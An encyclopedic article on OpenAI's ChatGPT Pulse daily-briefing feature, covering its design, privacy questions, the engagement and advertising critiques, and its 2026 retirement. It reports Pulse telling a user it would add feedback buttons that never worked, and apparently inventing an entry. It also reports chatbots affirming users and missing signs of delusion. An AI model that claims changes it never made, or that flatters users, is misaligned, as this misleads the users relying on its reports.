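# ChatGPT Pulse: OpenAI's daily briefing feature and its reception

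## What ChatGPT Pulse was and how it worked

ChatGPT Pulse was a feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that researched topics for a user overnight and delivered a short set of illustrated summaries the next morning. OpenAI released it as a preview on 25 September 2025, at first only in the mobile app and only to subscribers of Pro, ChatGPT's most expensive individual plan. Pro cost $200 a month at the launch, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Pulse in Preview*. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would close Pulse within 14 days, and it has since retired the feature.

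Pulse was an early proactive assistant, an AI system that starts work or offers information the user hasn't specifically requested, whereas a chatbot normally responds to questions. According to the launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), OpenAI planned to learn from how Pro subscribers used it, then extend it to Plus subscribers and eventually to everyone.

When Pulse launched, the chief executive of OpenAI's Applications division was Fidji Simo, a former head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The division brought together the business and operational teams that turned OpenAI's research into products for the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced Simo's appointment that May in *OpenAI Expands Leadership with Fidji Simo* (2025). Nick Turley was head of ChatGPT, according to a post on *Simon Willison's Weblog* three days after the launch (Willison, 2025).

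### The daily cycle

Pulse ran once a day. The fullest description of the cycle is in a help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, whose wording dates from June 2026, so some details may differ from those at launch. Each night the system drew on these signals:

- memory, which is ChatGPT's use of saved facts and past conversations to personalise what it produces
- the user's ratings of earlier summaries, given as a thumbs up or thumbs down
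- requests that the user had made through a control called Curate
- connected apps, which are outside services that a user allows ChatGPT to read, in this case Gmail and Google Calendar
- news and trends, including subjects next to those the user had already explored

News and trends were the only signal that did not come from the user. In its launch post, OpenAI named memory, chat history, feedback and connected apps, but not news and trends. On its help page, it said it included them to balance personalisation and discovery.

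Curate was the most direct way to steer the next edition. Users tapped it and typed what they wanted researched, such as a Friday roundup of local events or professional tennis news for the following day. They could also tell Pulse what to leave out. OpenAI aimed to include requests made before 10pm local time in the next morning's edition, though it warned that timing could vary. Pulse also asked users questions. One screen in the launch post asked what the user preferred when travelling and offered family-friendly hotels, one-of-a-kind experiences or affordable options, with a box for typing their own answer. Users could view and delete their past feedback.

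OpenAI had tested Pulse with college students in a group called the ChatGPT Lab. Although Pulse was meant to act without a request, OpenAI reported that many of the students found it useful only once they started telling it what they wanted to see, so the company added more ways to give feedback.

The system chose the day's topics from these signals. In the launch post, the help page and its running changelog, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, OpenAI did not explain how the system ranked possible topics, how heavily a thumbs down counted against a subject that came up often in chats, or how an edition divided its space between familiar subjects and new ones. The omission bears on the later argument over what Pulse was for, because a ranking designed to help people and one designed to bring them back can use exactly the same signals. An outsider who knows only the signals cannot tell which kind Pulse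 used.

Pulse then did the research, which OpenAI called asynchronous because it happened while the user was away. Simo wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, an essay that accompanied the launch, that Pulse used reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer. The results included Formula One updates and advice on restaurant menus, so Pulse must have searched the web as well as the user's own records. OpenAI did not list the sources Pulse searched or describe how it checked the results.

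Topics also had to pass safety checks meant to keep out harmful content that broke OpenAI's policies. The company described the checks as layered but did not explain the layers. It is unclear whether they ran on a proposed topic before the research began or on the finished text. Before the launch, a reporter asked whether personalised research might reinforce a user's worrying patterns of thought. Christina Kaplan, who led personalisation and productivity for ChatGPT, answered that there were "a number of safety filtrations and restrictions" and that the policy and safety teams were looking into the matter. OpenAI had supplied no specifics when The Verge published the exchange in *OpenAI really, really wants you to start your day with ChatGPT Pulse* (Field, 2025).

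Each morning, the user received five to ten cards, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). Each card was an illustrated summary that opened into a fuller report. OpenAI's launch post included a card from Isaac Seiler, a student who had talked to ChatGPT the day before about fitting time off into a grant period in Taiwan. The card suggested timing those breaks to the dates when train tickets went on sale, which Seiler called several logical steps ahead of the conversation. OpenAI chose this example for its own announcement, so it is best read as a case of Pulse working well. The same post warned that a user might get tips for a project that was already finished.

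Users could ask follow-up questions about each card. For example, someone whose card described new hiking trails could ask about the weekend weather there. A closing message after the last card had a button for curating the next day's edition. OpenAI deleted each card after one day unless the user saved it as a chat or asked a question about it. Either action added the card to the user's conversation history, where it stayed until the user deleted it.

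### An example: a run before dinner

The day before the launch, Kaplan showed The Verge a personal edition of Pulse. Kaplan, who ate no dairy, planned to go running that evening and then to a work team dinner at the restaurant KAIYO Rooftop. One card offered a way to "flow smoothly from your run into dinner". It mapped a route of 45 to 50 minutes that ended near the restaurant, with some spare time and a fallback in case the schedule got tight. Another card, labeled a dinner strategy, suggested what to order on a dairy-free diet.

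Field reported that the edition drew on Kaplan's calendar, past requests and chat history, without matching each detail to its source. The likeliest matches are these:

| Part of the briefing | Personal detail behind it | Probable signal | What research had to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when the run should end | Team dinner that evening | Google Calendar | The restaurant's location |
| A route of 45 to 50 minutes | Plan to run before dinner | Calendar or a past chat | A route of suitable length |
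| Advice on what to order | Dairy-free diet | Memory or past chats | The restaurant's menu |

The run is the row whose source is unclear, since people put runs in their calendars and also mention them in chats. The example shows that Pulse added a way to combine information from the tools it drew on. A calendar could have reminded Kaplan of the dinner, but it would not have accounted for the diet, and ChatGPT's memory of the diet was of no use until Pulse connected it to that evening's restaurant.

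Other cards in the edition each drew on a single signal. Kaplan had asked for a daily core or Pilates routine, and Pulse included one. It also offered a plan for fuel stops on an upcoming birthday hike and, because Kaplan had travelled the day before, a recovery exercise.

Members of the product team showed similar results at a press briefing the same day. Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* lists research on Halloween costumes, sightseeing ideas for a trip to Arizona, a personal news briefing and, again, suitable dishes for someone's upcoming restaurant dinner, this time for a pescatarian. These examples all came from OpenAI employees' own editions. For a subscriber who kept email and calendar disconnected, Pulse would have built an edition from chats, memory, feedback and news, and it could have included suggestions for a dinner only if the subscriber had mentioned the dinner to ChatGPT.

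### Permissions and training data

Pulse worked only if the user had switched on both parts of memory, one that let ChatGPT refer to saved facts and one that let it refer to past chats. Turning off the use of memories in suggestions also turned off Pulse. A separate switch removed Pulse from the main chat window but left it running, with an entry in the sidebar.

Gmail and Google Calendar were off by default in Pulse, and connecting them to ChatGPT did not turn them on. Pro subscribers had been able to connect both to ordinary chats since 12 August 2025, according to OpenAI's release notes, and ChatGPT consulted them when they were relevant to a conversation. Pulse had to read them at night, outside any conversation, and OpenAI required a further permission for this. Kaplan told The Verge that people who had already connected the apps would see a prompt and have to click "Accept". The help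 page later described the control as a setting within each app labelled "Allow proactive activity". Users could withdraw the permission at any time. Critics still had privacy objections. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), for example, raised the concern that people would overshare in return for better recommendations.

Whether OpenAI could train its models on a user's data depended on the data's source. OpenAI said it would not train on content from Gmail and Calendar. It could train on Pulse conversations and interactions that had become part of the user's chat history, if the user had left on a general ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone". On that wording, the rule did not cover cards the user ignored, because they never entered the chat history.

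OpenAI's rules on training left two cases unclear. If a card summarised an email and the user then discussed the card with ChatGPT, OpenAI could train on the discussion but not the email, and it did not explain how it would separate them. Kaplan told Field that a user's feedback would improve only that user's own Pulse, but the help page allowed training on "interactions" in the chat history, and OpenAI did not specify whether these included ratings on saved cards.

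### Why Pulse began on the Pro plan

Four days before the launch, Altman posted that OpenAI was about to release some "compute-intensive offerings" and that, because of their cost, some would go only to Pro subscribers at first. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s 'compute-intensive' next act better be dazzling* (2025) reproduced the post, which did not mention Pulse by name. On 13 October 2025, in OpenAI's podcast episode *OpenAI x Broadcom* (2025), OpenAI president Greg Brockman gave Pulse as an example of ChatGPT working behind the scenes and said OpenAI could offer it only to Pro subscribers because "that's the amount of compute that we have available".

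Pulse was expensive to run because it used computing power every night for each person who had the feature on, including those who would not open the app in the morning. An ordinary chat uses computing power only when somebody asks a question. Reasoning models also use more of it than models that answer at once. Brockman's ideal was an agent running around the clock for every person, which would take something like ten billion chips. Brockman said the industry was nowhere near able to build that many.

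In the launch post, OpenAI had given a different reason for starting small. It wanted to learn from early use and improve the product before Plus subscribers got it. Both reasons can be true, but they suggest different timelines for a wider release. A trial can end once the product is good enough, while a shortage of computing power lasts until chips become more plentiful or each edition needs less of it, however much subscribers like the product.

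OpenAI first extended Pulse to more devices. It made the feature available on the web on 29 October 2025 and began adding it to its Atlas browser, both only for Pro subscribers.

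## The case for an assistant that acts first

OpenAI hoped to bring Pulse to everyone because it believed that most people got far less out of ChatGPT than they could. Simo argued this at length in the launch essay. The product team also argued that the design would save people time, because each briefing stopped after a few cards.

### Simo's argument

Simo began by saying that chat let people with no technical training use AI, but they still had to know what it could do and give it specific instructions. Someone who doesn't know that ChatGPT can plan a run around a dinner booking, for example, won't ask it to. OpenAI added in its launch post that chat left users responsible for the next step.

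AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, solved only part of the problem. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out a task from start to finish, but most agents still waited for instructions. Simo expected the "real breakthrough" to come from assistants that understood people's goals and worked towards them without a prompt.

Simo also argued that AI could in time give everyone the help that only the wealthiest had been able to afford, and that Pulse was the first step. Rich people, she said, had always had assistants who knew their preferences, anticipated their needs and handled everything from appointments and travel to shopping for clothes. The average US household spent nearly 20 hours a week on domestic work, logistics and errands.

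Simo also wrote that most people had used only a fraction of what reasoning models could do. Pulse applied those models to everyday life without users having to work out which of their problems called for one.

*AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (2025), which Simo published two months earlier, makes much of the same argument and includes the same 20-hour figure. Neither piece gives a source for the figure. The earlier essay also cites a precedent from Simo's years at Instacart. In 2012, paying someone to buy groceries seemed a luxury for the ultra-wealthy, but by 2025, according to Simo, Instacart's users mirrored the US population. This is fair evidence that technology can make a service for the rich commonplace. But an Instacart shopper does the whole errand, whereas Pulse could only suggest how to do one.

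The 20 hours are a poor guide to how much time Pulse could save. They include domestic work, which a research briefing does little to shorten, and Simo did not estimate how many of the hours are spent planning and looking things up.

Simo mostly used Pulse to discover things. It found emerging treatments for a health condition, painting techniques and weekend events for the family. The health example fits the argument best. In the earlier essay, Simo described hiring a tutor from Stanford in biology and genetics in response to a poorly understood chronic illness, which few patients could afford to do. A nightly search for new treatments would give other patients a little of that help, though a mistaken summary of a treatment would do more harm than a mistaken painting tip.

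### What "steerable" meant in practice

Simo insisted that Pulse was "steerable" as well as proactive. She said feedback would shape its work, as with any other assistant, and users would always stay in control. Users could steer it mainly through Curate and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

One subscriber, EricGT, tested Pulse in January 2026 and kept notes in *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. During CES, a consumer electronics show, EricGT used Curate to ask for hourly updates. Pulse sent five and then stopped. EricGT also asked for thumbs up and thumbs down buttons beside each item. Pulse replied that it would add them and described the new format, but the buttons never worked. Another user in the thread, who had never updated their request, was still getting suggestions about subjects requested one or two months before. In these accounts,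 Pulse followed instructions about subjects fairly well, but it sometimes said it would make format changes that it did not make, and users had to keep their requests up to date.

EricGT thought the results were worth the effort, but compared that effort to prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for AI. This is a problem for Simo's argument, because Pulse was supposed to help people who lacked that skill.

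Altman described a less demanding kind of effort. NDTV's *What Is Pulse?* quoted a launch-day post in which he called Pulse "my favorite feature of ChatGPT so far" and said it worked very well for people who told ChatGPT what was important to them. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduced the longer text, which has two examples: mentioning a wish to visit Bora Bora someday, or an interest in the development of a six-month-old child. Anyone can make a remark like that without knowing what AI can do. So a weaker form of Simo's argument holds: Pulse required less skill than chat did, but still took work to use well.

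### How far the comparison with a human assistant holds

The comparison with a human assistant explains much of Pulse's design. To anticipate an employer's needs, assistants have to know that person's plans and tastes, and Pulse likewise depended on its users' personal data. Assistants also improve with correction. Employers value them for saving time, and by that standard Pulse would have failed if it had used up its readers' mornings.

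Pulse least resembles the human assistants in Simo's essay in the actions it takes. They book trips and manage appointments, while Pulse followed up on projects, suggested resources and reminded people of commitments. Adam Fry, OpenAI's product lead for proactive experiences in ChatGPT, told Platformer that the team had built Pulse to think proactively, work asynchronously and turn the results into "a set of insights and updates". OpenAI called Pulse the simplest form of a future in which AI systems would also plan and take "helpful actions".

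Good assistants also know when to keep quiet. Axios recalled the bad reputation of Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office, and noted that some users already found ChatGPT's memory intrusive. Samir Ahmed, who led OpenAI's personalisation team, had told Axios that June that being helpful rather than annoying was the company's "north star". Pulse limited interruptions by running once a day, but it produced an edition every morning, even when little had happened the day before and a human assistant could have skipped the briefing. EricGT wrote that the edition for the first Sunday of January 2026 "landed with a thud".

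A human assistant normally works for one employer, who sets the priorities, and gains nothing if that employer spends longer talking to them. OpenAI, by contrast, ran Pulse for all its Pro subscribers, decided how it chose topics, and had a product to grow. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argued that the company's goals matched its users', because people whom ChatGPT helped would want to stay subscribed for the long term. That reasoning suited Pulse at its launch, when every user was a paying subscriber who could cancel. It is less convincing for people who pay nothing, and Simo's argument depended on reaching them too.

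Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had doubts about the word "assistant." The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky interviewed Turley for *Inside ChatGPT* in August 2025, seven weeks before Pulse came out. Turley said that OpenAI had set out to build a "super assistant" and in some ways still wanted to, but that few people outside Silicon Valley management could relate to having one. Most people, Turley said, did not go through life looking for things to delegate and had to learn what another intelligence could do for them. This supports Simo's case for making the first move, since people who never think of delegating will not ask. It also means that much of the public had never felt the lack of an assistant, so OpenAI could not assume people wanted one.

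Turley wanted ChatGPT to understand a person's overarching goals, act on their behalf as a capable human with a computer would, and get to know them over time. Pulse covered only part of this plan for ChatGPT as a whole. It made some progress on understanding people's goals and getting to know them, but it left the acting to the user.

### Time spent and retention

If an assistant is supposed to save time, the hours people spend with it are a bad measure of success. Turley told Rachitsky that OpenAI did not care "at all" how much time people spent in ChatGPT and had no incentive to keep them there for long, because people who really liked it would subscribe. The company looked instead at retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. Turley was happy if people were still using ChatGPT after three months, for example. Rachitsky mentioned retention of about 90% after one month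 and 80% after six. Turley did not confirm those figures but called the real numbers "really exciting".

OpenAI had taken the same position that week in a post on what it was optimising ChatGPT for, probably the one Turley told Rachitsky he had just written. OpenAI wrote that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that they found ChatGPT useful.

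Retention is a better measure of a tool like this than time spent, because it rightly counts someone who gets an answer in two minutes and comes back the next week as a success. But people also come back out of habit, and a return rate cannot distinguish habit from usefulness. This is a particular problem for Pulse, which gave subscribers something new to open every morning.

Turley roughly estimated that a third of the improvement in ChatGPT's retention came from better models, a third from new capabilities such as search and memory, and a third from ordinary product work, such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. Pulse used search and memory every night, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a daily briefing even if it paid no attention to time spent.

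### Why each edition ended

The team's main evidence that Pulse would not waste people's time was that each edition ended. In the example in OpenAI's launch post, Pulse closed with "That's all for today", listed the next day's planned subjects (travel ideas, parenting tips and science-fiction novels) and asked what else the user would like to see. "This experience ends," Ahmed told Field, adding that the team had designed it to work for people and not to keep them scrolling.

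Ahmed was concerned about social media's endless scroll, in which an app loads more items as the user nears the bottom of the screen. A company can then lengthen a visit by choosing the next item well. Because Pulse delivered a limited number of cards, choosing them better could make an edition more useful or more tempting, but not longer.

Pulse limited the length of each edition but little else. Users could continue by asking ChatGPT about a card, and the list of the next day's subjects gave them a reason to return. Critics replied that Pulse was still a feed, even if it was finite. OpenAI was also exploring ways for Pulse to deliver work throughout the day, such as a quick check before a meeting or a reminder to revisit a draft. That would have made Pulse more like a human assistant, who speaks up when something becomes relevant, but would also have weakened the promise that the experience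 ends.

### The comparison with Vibes

Meta released Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app, on the same day as Pulse, and some commentators compared the two in OpenAI's favor. Reece (2025), the creator of the blogging service Micro.blog, compared Simo's list of personal uses with Mark Zuckerberg's announcement of Vibes. He concluded that OpenAI was a different kind of company from Meta and should not let an advertising business distract it. The Limitless Podcast called Vibes addictive and Pulse productive. Its hosts had some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since the same episode promoted an upcoming interview with Pulse's creators. Bankless published that interview on 7 October under the flattering title *We Interviewed The Team Behind ChatGPT's #1 Feature* (2025).

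Vibes had defenders too, including Stratechery's *The AI Slop Era Arrives*, which acknowledged that the internet hated it but called it compelling and a fascinating look at a future in virtual reality. The contrast between the two companies soon weakened when OpenAI released its own TikTok-style video app with Sora 2. *OpenAI, Meta Diversify AI Product Lines*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covered the video apps together with Pulse and described the new products as attempts to boost revenue and engagement.

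Simo compared Pulse to a personal assistant, so being more useful than a stream of generated videos is a low standard for it. People who used Pulse for days or weeks offer better evidence of its usefulness.

### Reviews from regular users

Reece took out a Pro subscription to try Pulse and did not connect email or a calendar. The first edition included cards on cleaner AI-generated image descriptions, video processing, the latest release of the website-building tool Hugo, and sights in Oregon that might suit a Micro.blog photo challenge. Reece found Pulse impressive and "actually useful", but thought Pro was expensive and did not plan to keep it. Six weeks after the launch, Reece was still reading Pulse every day and called it "my favorite product of the year". Recent cards covered rail trips from Barcelona and Catalan phrases for someone thinking about Spain, with work topics further down.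 Reece's continued use of Pulse at that price, after planning to cancel, is stronger evidence that it is useful than the praise is.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Can AI replace your morning newsletter?*, a columnist describes using Pulse for several days and liking how it connected the news to the columnist's work. For example, Pulse found a new report on bot security the morning it was released. The edition focused heavily on work, which the columnist welcomed because they preferred an executive assistant to a butler. But Pulse would have to avoid missing things, repeating itself and padding an edition when it had nothing useful to include.

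In January 2026, EricGT recorded both good and bad results from Pulse within the same fortnight. Pulse picked out an 18-hour-old proposal from more than 5,000 issues in a software project because it matched a problem EricGT cared about. It also warned that Google was removing a Chrome developer tools feature that EricGT sometimes used. On 5 January, however, the links in an 18-item research roundup were dead, and many titles were too inaccurate to help find the originals. The links worked again on 8 January, but five days later one led nowhere, and EricGT suspected that Pulse had invented the whole entry. EricGT was still optimistic about Pulse.

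Reece also expected Pulse to benefit websites by sending them readers who would never have thought to look for them, but this depends on links that work and readers who follow them. Reece did not expect enough of these visits to make up for the Google searches that chatbots were replacing. The Fast Company Middle East columnist was more pessimistic and expected news providers to become wholesalers of raw information for AI to summarise.

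All three reviewers worked in software or media and already used ChatGPT for work. Simo had argued that Pulse would help people who did not know what to ask the most, but few such people were likely to be paying $200 a month for a chatbot.

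## The case that Pulse was a feed built to form a habit

Several critics liked parts of Pulse but worried because it resembled social media, where companies had learned to bring people back every day and sell their attention to advertisers. Others objected to how much Pulse needed to know about its users, or doubted that people wanted help they hadn't asked for.

### A recommendation feed in the language of assistants

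In *Sam Altman's Plan to Turn ChatGPT Into a Feed*, published on New York Magazine's news site Intelligencer, John Herrman objected to the language Altman used to announce Pulse. Altman had said that Pulse "works for you overnight" and delivers a "custom-generated set of stuff you might be interested in", much as a very competent personal assistant might. Herrman thought Altman had come to speak only in the jargon of generative AI, in which software that picks items for a reader becomes an agent with its own talents. Most other people, Herrman wrote, would see "something less futuristic than familiar: a recommendation feed".

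A recommendation feed is a list of items that software picks for each person by predicting what will interest them. Pulse fits this definition because it chose topics based on what the user had discussed and rated. But a social feed mostly ranks posts that already exist, while Pulse did new research and wrote each card for one reader. A feed that only ranked existing posts could not have planned Kaplan's run around a dinner booking. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI, Meta Diversify AI Product Lines* called Pulse "a genuinely fresh idea" for this reason.

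In the subtitle of a Platformer column on the launch, Casey Newton called Pulse "a new feed to scroll" and asked "Sound familiar?" But in the column itself, Newton called it "a notable step" towards personalised tools that work continuously in the background. Newton also disclosed having a boyfriend who worked at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. That is a reason to read the criticism with some care, though Herrman made much the same criticism.

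OpenAI replied that Pulse had a deliberate stopping point. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Pulse to proactively write you morning briefs*, Fry told Zeff (2025) that the team chose it to set Pulse apart from social media apps optimised for engagement.

### How a feed that ends can still build a habit

Engagement-driven design means designing a product to increase how often or how long people use it, whether or not that serves them. Fry's reply is about how long people use Pulse, but a feed that ends can still affect how often they come back, and several parts of Pulse encouraged them to come daily. A new edition arrived every morning, when many people look at their phones, and Zeff thought OpenAI wanted them to check ChatGPT first thing, as they would social media or a news app. Cards disappeared after a day, so anyone who skipped a day missed that day's cards. The closing message named the next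 day's subjects. Because editions varied in quality, readers had to open each one to find out whether it was good.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Pulse is here* said the daily limit avoids keeping people glued to a feed. It also described Pulse as a way to keep people chatting when they had no question in mind, and left readers to decide whether it was "chatbait". Bloomberg suggested that each card might be "an excuse to begin a conversation", in which case a visit could continue after the last card.

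OpenAI openly tracked how often people returned. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, which summarises reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI wanted people to log in daily, that engagement metrics were influencing how the company tuned its models, and that some employees objected. These claims are about ChatGPT as a whole, so they are evidence of a motive but reveal little about what the Pulse team did.

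A daily habit isn't harmful in itself. People have read newspapers every morning for generations, and Reece kept reading Pulse because of what it found. Pulse published even on quiet days, which looks more suspicious because a briefing meant to form a habit has to offer something every morning. But a simple overnight schedule would have had the same result, so daily publication doesn't show whether OpenAI intended to form a habit.

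### The prediction that advertising would follow

Pete Pachal, a columnist who tried Pulse for Fast Company Middle East, expected that if people took to it, media, marketing and public relations companies would compete for a place in it. He reasoned that advertising follows attention and that OpenAI needed the money. Pachal (2025) made the same argument on his own site in *AI is becoming your morning briefing, and the media should worry*, where he also said he was impressed by how useful Pulse was.

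OpenAI's finances made it plausible that Pulse was built to form a habit. According to *OpenAI, Meta Diversify AI Product Lines*, chatbot subscriptions brought in roughly 80% of OpenAI's revenue, but only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users subscribed. Giving a feature as expensive as Pulse to nonpaying users would have added a large cost with no income to cover it. OpenAI had also just launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and earned OpenAI a fee on each sale. The company said these fees would not influence ChatGPT's suggestions.

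Newton compared OpenAI with Facebook in Platformer's *OpenAI's platform play*, written after OpenAI's developer conference on 6 October 2025. In 2007, Facebook let outside developers build on its users' interests and friendships before it had decided how to make money from them. Later it required popular apps to use its own currency and took 30% of each transaction. The games company Zynga at one point accounted for 12% of Facebook's revenue. OpenAI had now released Pulse, which Newton called its "first feed", followed by shopping, a social video app and a way to use other companies' apps inside ChatGPT. Newton could imagine OpenAI auctioning prominent positions for those apps to the highest bidder, which would make ChatGPT less useful. The same concern would apply to a Pulse card recommending a restaurant.

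Altman told Newton that people trust ChatGPT because they feel it is trying to help them, even when it makes mistakes. He said that taking payment for something "instead of showing you what we think is best" would destroy that trust very quickly. Brockman was less definite, saying there was "a lot of nuance" because OpenAI did not always know which product was best.

At the same event, executives told reporters that the company was discussing advertising in Pulse, according to Field's *Sam Altman says there are no current plans for ads within ChatGPT Pulse*. Altman said there were "no current plans" but praised Instagram's ads and left open the possibility of similarly relevant ones in Pulse. He added that OpenAI approached ads "with great caution". This was softer than his position a year earlier. In October 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets a Meta-style makeover with ads* (2026), he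 had found ads in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and called them "a last resort".

Critics also pointed to the people OpenAI had hired. Simo had been a key architect of Facebook's advertising business, and The Information counted about 630 former Meta employees among OpenAI's staff of roughly 3,000. Simo told employees at her first all-hands meeting that she did not want to redo her time at Meta. Employees' past jobs are weak evidence of a company's plans, but two reports about what OpenAI was doing are stronger evidence. Digiday reported that Simo was looking for someone to run all of OpenAI's efforts to make money, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI was considering ads based on ChatGPT's memory, which Pulse also relied on.

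OpenAI later tested ads on ChatGPT's free and lower-cost plans, as *ChatGPT Shows Ads* describes. The company promised that advertising would never drive ChatGPT's responses. That promise is easier to check for an answer than for a feed. Someone who asks a question can judge whether the answer addresses it, but Pulse users didn't ask for particular cards, and an advertiser would gain most from influencing which subjects came up.

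### A better briefing in return for more disclosure

The edition that Kaplan showed Field illustrated how Pulse could lead to the oversharing that Axios feared. It included the question "What's on your mind lately?", a promise that the answer would be remembered for the next day's update, and suggested openings such as "My upcoming plans include…" A user who filled in the blank could expect a more relevant edition the next morning, so Pulse rewarded disclosure quickly and was most useful to the people who disclosed the most.

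AI agents need plenty of personal data to be useful, and Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) described Pulse and ChatGPT Agent as stepping stones that would gradually get people used to sharing data from their other apps. It said that people voluntarily give AI companies far more context than social media companies and advertisers collect, which helps the software make sense of the data. The article concluded that how much to share was up to the user "for now".

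OpenAI replied that connected apps were off by default. This protected anyone who did not want to connect them, but it didn't really answer Gizmodo's point that people would agree to a little more each time.

Permission also does not stop an attack. heise online's *Proactive AI chatbot* mentioned a recently discovered flaw in ChatGPT Agent that let attackers use its email connection to extract personal data from messages. heise online did not report the same flaw in Pulse, but Pulse did read Gmail overnight, when the user was not there to notice anything odd.

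Kaplan also gave Field a broader assurance: "Your Pulse is between you and ChatGPT." On its own, this made Pulse sound more private than it was. It was consistent with her statement that feedback was meant to affect only that user's briefing, but in the same answer she said that the implications for training data were "the exact same as regular ChatGPT conversations". Unless the user had opted out, a conversation that began with a card could therefore help train models that everyone used.

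### Troubling thoughts and the next day's cards

Field had asked Kaplan whether Pulse could push someone into an echo chamber, but got no details of the filters meant to prevent it. The concern arises because Pulse drew on users' chat history to choose topics. Suppose someone spends several evenings asking ChatGPT whether the neighbours are spying on them. Pulse might treat surveillance as an interest, research it overnight and deliver a card about hidden cameras. If the person asks a question about the card, that exchange is added to their chat history and could make Pulse more likely to return to the subject. With an ordinary chatbot, the person has to bring the subject up each time.

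OpenAI's general safety checks may not have caught a card like that, because an article about hidden cameras is harmless to most readers. OpenAI did not say whether the checks considered who would receive the card. Users could tell Pulse to drop a subject, but someone preoccupied with a fear is unlikely to do so. The news and trends in each edition might have helped by bringing in other subjects.

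OpenAI already knew that its chatbot could handle such conversations badly. Seven weeks before the launch, it acknowledged in a post on what it was optimising ChatGPT for that its 4o model had, in rare cases, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It was working with more than 90 physicians and developing tools to detect distress, and it had begun suggesting breaks during long sessions. Break reminders would do little about Pulse, because it could bring up the same subject every day in visits that lasted only a few minutes.

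Newton had worried about personalised chatbots since that March. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* predicted that these chatbots would become more engaging than social media feeds, partly because companies program them to almost always affirm their users. The column discussed two new studies by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, and Newton cautioned that their conclusions needed further support. Field had raised a possible harm from Pulse itself but did not report a case of it.

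### Whether people want unrequested help

heise online took OpenAI's complaint that chat left the next step to users to mean that OpenAI thinks people like to hand over responsibility, and observed drily that simply not wanting to solve a problem or learn anything did not seem to be an option. It saw the same attitude across the industry. Microsoft's Recall regularly took screenshots of what people were doing, and Mark Zuckerberg wanted an assistant in smart glasses that saw and heard everything its wearer did. All of these companies apparently believed that AI helps most when it knows what people need before they do.

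Newton asked how often anyone would want a language model to "tap you on the shoulder". Axios, citing Clippy, was blunter: "Nobody wants to be bugged by a bot." The comparison is a little unfair, since Pulse did not interrupt people while they were writing. But like Clippy, it could guess wrong about what someone was trying to do, and OpenAI left users to correct the guesses.

The Tom's Guide writer also wondered at first why anyone would want Pulse, then decided it might be useful because she was "already addicted to Apple News and Google News". So some people did want a briefing they had not asked for. But she wanted it for the same reason she liked news feeds, which supports Herrman's description of Pulse at least as well as Simo's.

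### The product and what it might have become

The objections about habit, disclosure and troubling thoughts applied to Pulse from launch, and OpenAI could not have answered any of them by promising never to run ads.

The advertising objection depended on something OpenAI had not yet done. The Clippy comparison would have been much fairer if OpenAI had carried out its idea of delivering updates throughout the day. Zeff reported that OpenAI eventually wanted Pulse to make restaurant reservations and draft emails for users to approve, which would have made a wrong guess more serious.

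Pulse's price connects the two groups of objections. A Pro subscriber paid the same $200 whether they opened Pulse once a month or every day, so OpenAI gained from a daily habit only if the habit kept them subscribed. But OpenAI had said it wanted to build a free Pulse. On a free plan with advertising, every visit could have earned money, so OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to care how often the expiring cards and the preview of tomorrow brought people back.

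## What happened to Pulse and what it shows

OpenAI never released Pulse to free users or Plus subscribers, and it closed the feature after about nine months on the plan where it had started. Supporters and critics had both based many of their predictions on a far larger audience than Pulse ever had.

### The code red memo

On Monday 1 December 2025, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and asking for a "surge" of work to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). An Associated Press story in Newsday, citing the Wall Street Journal, listed the delayed projects as advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and "a personal assistant called Pulse".

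OpenAI declared the code red mainly because of Google. Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which did well on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, and had added it to Google Search the same day. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). OpenAI had declared code reds before. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), chief research officer Mark Chen said the company used them to tell employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on one goal. Pulse was apparently a lower priority by then, although Altman had called it his favourite ChatGPT feature less than ten weeks earlier.

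It is unclear what OpenAI delayed. Pro subscribers already had Pulse, and EricGT was still receiving editions in January. The memo may have delayed the release to Plus, the connection of more apps or the idea of delivering updates throughout the day. OpenAI may also have moved people to other work, since Altman wanted ChatGPT itself to become faster, more reliable and more personal. In May 2026, OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT for Plus and Pro subscribers so that ordinary chats could draw more fully on past conversations and, where available, Gmail, which had been Pulse's main sources.

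### Retirement and scheduled tasks

On 17 June 2026, OpenAI announced that Pulse would close within 14 days. Subscribers could keep the cards they had saved as chats. For daily updates, OpenAI directed them to scheduled tasks, which are prompts that a user sets ChatGPT to run later or repeatedly.

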